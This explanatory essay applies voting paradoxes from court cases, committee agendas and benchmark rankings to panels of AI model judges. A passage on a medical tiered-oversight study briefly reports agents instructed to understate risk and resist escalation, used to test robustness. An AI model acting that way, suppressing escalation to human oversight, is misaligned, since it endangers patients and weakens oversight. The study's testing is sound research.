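In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), the nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a murder conviction. Oreste Fulminante had confessed in prison to a fellow inmate, a paid FBI informant who offered to protect him from other prisoners if he told the truth. The Arizona Supreme Court had ordered a new trial without that confession. A trial error is harmless if, beyond a reasonable doubt, it didn't affect the verdict, and whether the order should stand depended on three questions. Did the informant coerce the confession? If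 so, can using a coerced confession at trial ever be harmless? And was it harmless in this trial?

| Justices | Coerced? | Can the error be harmless? | Harmless here? | Result by their own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | yes | no | no | New trial |
| Scalia | yes | yes | yes | Conviction stands |
| Kennedy | no | yes | no | Conviction stands |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | no | yes | yes | Conviction stands |
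| Souter | no | yes | no vote | Conviction stands |
| Majority | yes, 5–4 | yes, 5–4 | no, 5–3 | Conviction stands, 5–4 |

Taken together, the majority answers to the three questions require a new trial, but five of the nine justices held views under which the conviction should stand. The case, in which the defendant faced a death sentence, is an example of the doctrinal paradox.

Justice Anthony Kennedy thought that nobody had coerced the confession, but he accepted the majority's finding of coercion for this case in order to give the Arizona court a clear mandate. His vote for a new trial made the final vote 5–4 in favour.

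The result also depended on justices answering questions that their own reasoning made irrelevant. All five votes that the error was not harmless came from justices who had lost one of the earlier votes. If each justice had skipped any question that their earlier answers made moot, only the five who found coercion would have reached the second question, and they would have decided, four to one, that such an error can never be harmless. Fulminante would still have received a new trial, but under the opposite rule on harmless error. The designer of a panel of model judges must also decide whether judges may skip such questions, as they may in *DLawBench*.

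### How courts live with the conflict

Voting on each issue separately doesn't always help the defendant. Rich and Knowlton (2025), in *Courts as Multivocal Group Agents*, retell a hypothetical appeal with two possible grounds, a coerced confession and an improperly chosen jury. One of three judges accepts the first ground, another accepts the second, and the third accepts neither. Each ground fails by two votes to one, although two judges think the defendant deserves a remedy.

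In *The One and the Many*, Kornhauser and Sager (1993) propose that a court hold a "metavote" on which voting method to use. The judges would first discuss matters such as whether the outcome or its rationale is more important, whether the issues are independent, and how serious the consequences are. In *The Many as One* (2004), they suggest that voting on outcomes suits groups that combine preferences, while voting on reasons suits groups trying to find the truth.

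If judges in a metavote already know which outcome each method would produce, they can vote for the method that gives the outcome they prefer. In *Fulminante*, the five justices whose own views favoured the conviction could have upheld it by choosing outcome voting. Kennedy's concurrence shows that judges don't always act this way, but a pipeline designer can avoid the risk by fixing the method before any judge sees the case.

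Rich and Knowlton argue that the conflict does less damage in courts than in other groups, because a court can preserve both sets of votes. In *R. v. Parranto*, the nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada split four, two, two and one across four opinions. The appeal still had a single outcome, and later courts could look for points on which several opinions agreed. A pipeline could likewise forward each judge's findings along with the verdict.

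Italian courts don't publish disagreements among their judges, so an outsider couldn't detect a case like *Fulminante* there. Even where courts do publish them, the known cases aren't enough to estimate how often such paradoxes occur. Scholars have found eleven U.S. Supreme Court decisions before 2010 with a closely related paradox, but to calculate a rate they would need to know how many cases had several linked issues and a divided court.

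### A flying club chooses its planes

In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), Plott and Levine describe how they tried to influence a vote in their own flying club by designing the agenda. The large club was about to choose a new fleet by majority vote at a single meeting. Earlier discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and members held strong and conflicting opinions. Plott and Levine designed the agenda to lead to a fleet they wanted, and the club chose that fleet.

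A meeting can't compare several hundred fleets in pairs. It has to vote on broader questions, each of which eliminates a whole group of fleets, and this gives the agenda setter more power than a bracket would. Here is a small invented example with five members:

| Members | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Small planes only | Mixed fleet | Large planes only |
| 2 | Large planes only | Mixed fleet | Small planes only |
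| 1 | Mixed fleet | Small planes only | Large planes only |

The mixed fleet beats each alternative by three votes to two, so it would win every knockout. But suppose the chair first asks whether the club wants one type of plane or a mixture, and each member votes for the side that includes their favourite. One type wins by four to one, and small planes then beat large ones. If the chair first asks whether to buy only large planes, the members vote no, and the mixed fleet then beats small planes.

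Members who looked ahead could prevent this, because the two who want large planes would back the mixed fleet to avoid their worst outcome. A coding pipeline that first chooses between a small patch and a full rewrite, and only then compares finished candidates, could eliminate the candidate that would have beaten all the others.

Plott and Levine followed the club's decision with laboratory research. They concluded that controlling the agenda alone can control a group's decision within a range of circumstances, but that nobody yet knew the limits of that range or the exact principles behind the influence. The club's decision is a single case, so it shows that a designed agenda can work but not how often.

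Later experiments tested other ways to steer a group. In *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, Plott and Merlob gave a designer control over subcommittees, chairs and voting rules. The designer could choose an outcome and move the group towards it, yet participants thought the process was fair. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that nobody manipulated a vote.

Committee members can also, in principle, punish a chair who exploits the voting order. Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* reports an experiment in which committees voted on a known series of yes-or-no proposals. Chairs ordered the proposals in their own favour, and members traded votes in ways that favoured early proposals. Members did little to punish the chairs, who returned other members' support more often than ordinary members did. Separate model judges with no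 memory of earlier votes could not retaliate in this way.

### How often human votes cycle

The frequency of majority cycles limits how often an agenda setter could change the winner by rearranging a bracket. Adrian Van Deemen's 2014 survey of research on human voters covered 265 elections and found cycles in 25, or about 9%. The true rate may be lower, because researchers have more reason to write about elections that contain cycles.

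Small groups seem more likely to have no option that beats every other. Andrew Myers analysed more than 10,000 non-political votes from an online service that collects full rankings. About 17% of votes with at least ten participants had no such option, compared with about 2% of those with at least 100. Panels of model judges usually have three to nine members, so the first figure is more relevant, though people choosing a restaurant or a book have little in common with models checking code.

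Political elections can produce cycles too. In the 2021 election for Ward 2 of the Minneapolis city council, three candidates beat one another in a circle by narrow margins. Researchers could detect the cycle only because voters had ranked the candidates and the individual ballots were available. Ordinary election results list first choices, which aren't enough to reveal a cycle.

### Benchmark rankings that shift when a model joins

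AI benchmarks are an exception to the shortage of public data, because many release every score. Gordienko and colleagues used the HELM data to test what happens when a new model joins a ranking. For each subject, they took the 15 most accurate models and ranked them by their average place on accuracy, speed and brevity. In 44 of the 57 subjects, adding one more model reversed the order of at least two of the original models.

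On world history, for example, adding Llama-2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, below Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15 other models. But it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed Claude 3 Opus, but not GPT-3.5, down a place on speed. A company could in principle overtake a rival on such a leaderboard by submitting a weak model with the right speed.

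Pairwise majority voting avoids this problem but risks cycles. To see how common they are, Gordienko and colleagues tested 83 sets of models with 42 combinations of metrics on every subject. The majority preference was transitive in 93.7% of cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings of the same size. The figure depended heavily on which metrics voted:

| Three metrics | Transitive majority |
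|---|---|
| Three measures of accuracy | 100% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 99.9% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 80.8% |

The accuracy measures nearly duplicate one another. They all check whether the model gave the correct answer, and differ in how much extra text or unusual formatting they tolerate. When two of them vote alongside a measure of speed, they usually outvote it. The ranking is then consistent mainly because one criterion controls it, much as five copies of the same model would control a panel of nine. The last row is a better guide to what happens when criteria compete, and about one case in five in that row lacked a transitive majority.

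The majority preference was also transitive less often when more models were compared. With three metrics, it was transitive in 98.3% of cases with three models, 94.0% with five and 80.0% with nine. A best-of-n pipeline with eight candidates and judges who each apply a different criterion is closer to the nine-model case, although in these results the voters are metrics and the candidates are whole models.

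A pipeline that needs only a winner does not need a full ranking. Gordienko and colleagues compared seven classifiers on accuracy, training time and prediction time, using 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results. Majority rule across the three criteria produced a complete ranking on only 40 datasets, but one classifier beat all the others on 61. On 18 of the remaining 19, the top cycle excluded at least one classifier, which left a shortlist. They suggest choosing from that shortlist by the criterion that matters most for the application.

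Even a clear winner may depend on small differences. Among the HELM cases with a transitive majority, altering running times by up to 10% could change the winner about 14% of the time. Server load alone could plausibly cause a difference of that size.

### Tiered oversight in medicine

Medical teams work in layers, with nurses, doctors and specialists passing difficult cases upwards. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built a research system of language models on this pattern and tested it on healthcare safety benchmarks, not in routine patient care.

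One model decides which kinds of expertise a case needs, and another assigns the recruited agents to tiers. The first tier has up to three agents for initial screening, the second up to two specialists, and the third a single senior expert. Each agent reports a risk level, its confidence, its reasoning and whether to escalate the case. Agents in the same tier can discuss the case and reach a joint decision.

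A case moves up a tier if two conditions hold:

- At least one agent asks for escalation, or the tier's joint decision does.
- The tier above agrees to take the case.

If the higher tier refuses, the case goes back down with feedback, so one cautious agent can request an escalation but can't complete it alone. The second tier accepted 85% of requests from the first, and the third accepted 70% of requests from the second. A synthesis model then reads all the opinions and discussions and writes the final assessment.

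With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system scored 62.0% on a test of medical triage, 4.9 percentage points above the next-best method. On a multiple-choice safety test it led by only 0.7 points, well within the uncertainty of about two points. A simple majority vote of five agents scored 85.2% on that test, compared with 90.8% for one model answering alone.

Kim and colleagues then removed or rearranged parts of the system. Safety fell most when they removed the first tier and least when they removed the third. They take this as evidence that the first tier is critical, but that tier has up to half of the agents, so the result may partly reflect how many agents they removed.

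A more informative test changed only which tiers used the stronger and weaker models. Putting the strongest models in the first tier did almost as well as using the strongest model everywhere, while putting the weakest first was less safe. This makes sense for a system with escalation, because later tiers can't correct a case that never reaches them. The usual plan is the reverse, with a cheap judge screening everything.

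The system also withstood hostile agents better than two other multi-agent systems did. Kim and colleagues instructed some agents to rate risks as low and resist escalation, and safety declined as the share of such agents grew. Their position probably matters too, because under the escalation rule a hostile agent in the first tier can't stop an honest colleague from requesting escalation, but one that controls the third tier can refuse every request. Moving one hostile agent from tier to tier would test this directly.

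Surprisingly, the system tended to request human help when its last agent was more confident, usually because that agent was confident that the case was dangerous. This is sensible for dangers the agents recognise, but it offers less protection when they are confident that a dangerous case is safe.

Six doctors also reviewed the system's work on 20 triage scenarios. They made their own decision on each case, then saw the agents' opinions and the path of escalation. The system was right on eight cases (40%) alone and 12 (60%) with the doctors' feedback. The doctors averaged 51.8%. Feedback corrected four answers and spoiled none, but if each change had been equally likely to help or harm, all four would have helped one time in 16. An answer counted as right if it matched a specified ethical priority, such as fairness or avoiding risk, so the scores don't measure what would happen to patients.

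The doctors agreed moderately about when the system needed human oversight, with a reliability of 0.61 for their average rating. They agreed much less about whether its recommendation was appropriate (0.26), and not at all about how well it had handled safety risks (−0.10). On those last two questions, the verdict would have depended substantially on which doctor was at the end of the pipeline.

### A tournament of research ideas

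Google's AI co-scientist, described in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025), combines almost every stage discussed so far. A scientist gives the system a research goal, and it proposes hypotheses and experiments. One agent generates hypotheses, partly through simulated debates, and another reviews them. A ranking agent then compares hypotheses in pairs in a tournament, using debates of several turns for the strongest and shorter comparisons for weaker ones. Another agent improves or combines promising hypotheses. A further agent summarises recurring criticisms, feeds them back to the other agents and writes an overview for the scientist.

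The tournament uses Elo ratings. New hypotheses start at 1,200 points, and each match moves points from the loser to the winner, with more points for an unexpected win. One defeat does not eliminate a hypothesis, as it would in a knockout. But the ratings still depend on the order of matches, because the points at stake in each match depend on the ratings at that moment.

Suppose three hypotheses start level and form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. If each match can move up to 32 points, a common setting, then playing the matches in that order gives:

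| Hypothesis | Final rating |
|---|---|
| C | 1,200.8 |
| B | 1,200.7 |
| A | 1,198.5 |

In all six possible orders, the winner of the last match finishes first. The differences are tiny and further matches could easily reverse them, but a system that passes only the top hypothesis to the next stage would ignore the size of the lead. The system also chooses which hypotheses compete, favouring pairs that are similar, new or highly rated, so two hypotheses may face quite different opponents.

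Google's evaluation gives reasons to take the output seriously. On difficult graduate-level science questions, higher-rated answers tended to be more accurate, and choosing the top-rated answer gave 78.4% accuracy. Experts assessed proposals on their own research problems, and laboratory tests supported some of the suggestions, including candidate drugs for a form of leukaemia. Gottweis and colleagues say that the longer debates reduce bias from the order in which a judge sees two hypotheses. But the evaluation covers the system as a whole and doesn't test whether a different order of matches would have sent different hypotheses to the laboratory.

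Two tests could answer that. Google could freeze a set of hypotheses, collect a verdict on every pair and recalculate the ratings under thousands of match orders. The verdicts would stay the same, so any change in the ratings would come from the order of the matches. Google could also restart the whole process from the same research goal, using different early pairings in some runs and the same pairings in others as a control. Early pairings could matter here because criticisms from early rounds influence which hypotheses the system writes later.

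The first test requires only the individual match results, with no new laboratory work. If Google published those results, outside researchers could run the test and count how many hypotheses had a path to first place.
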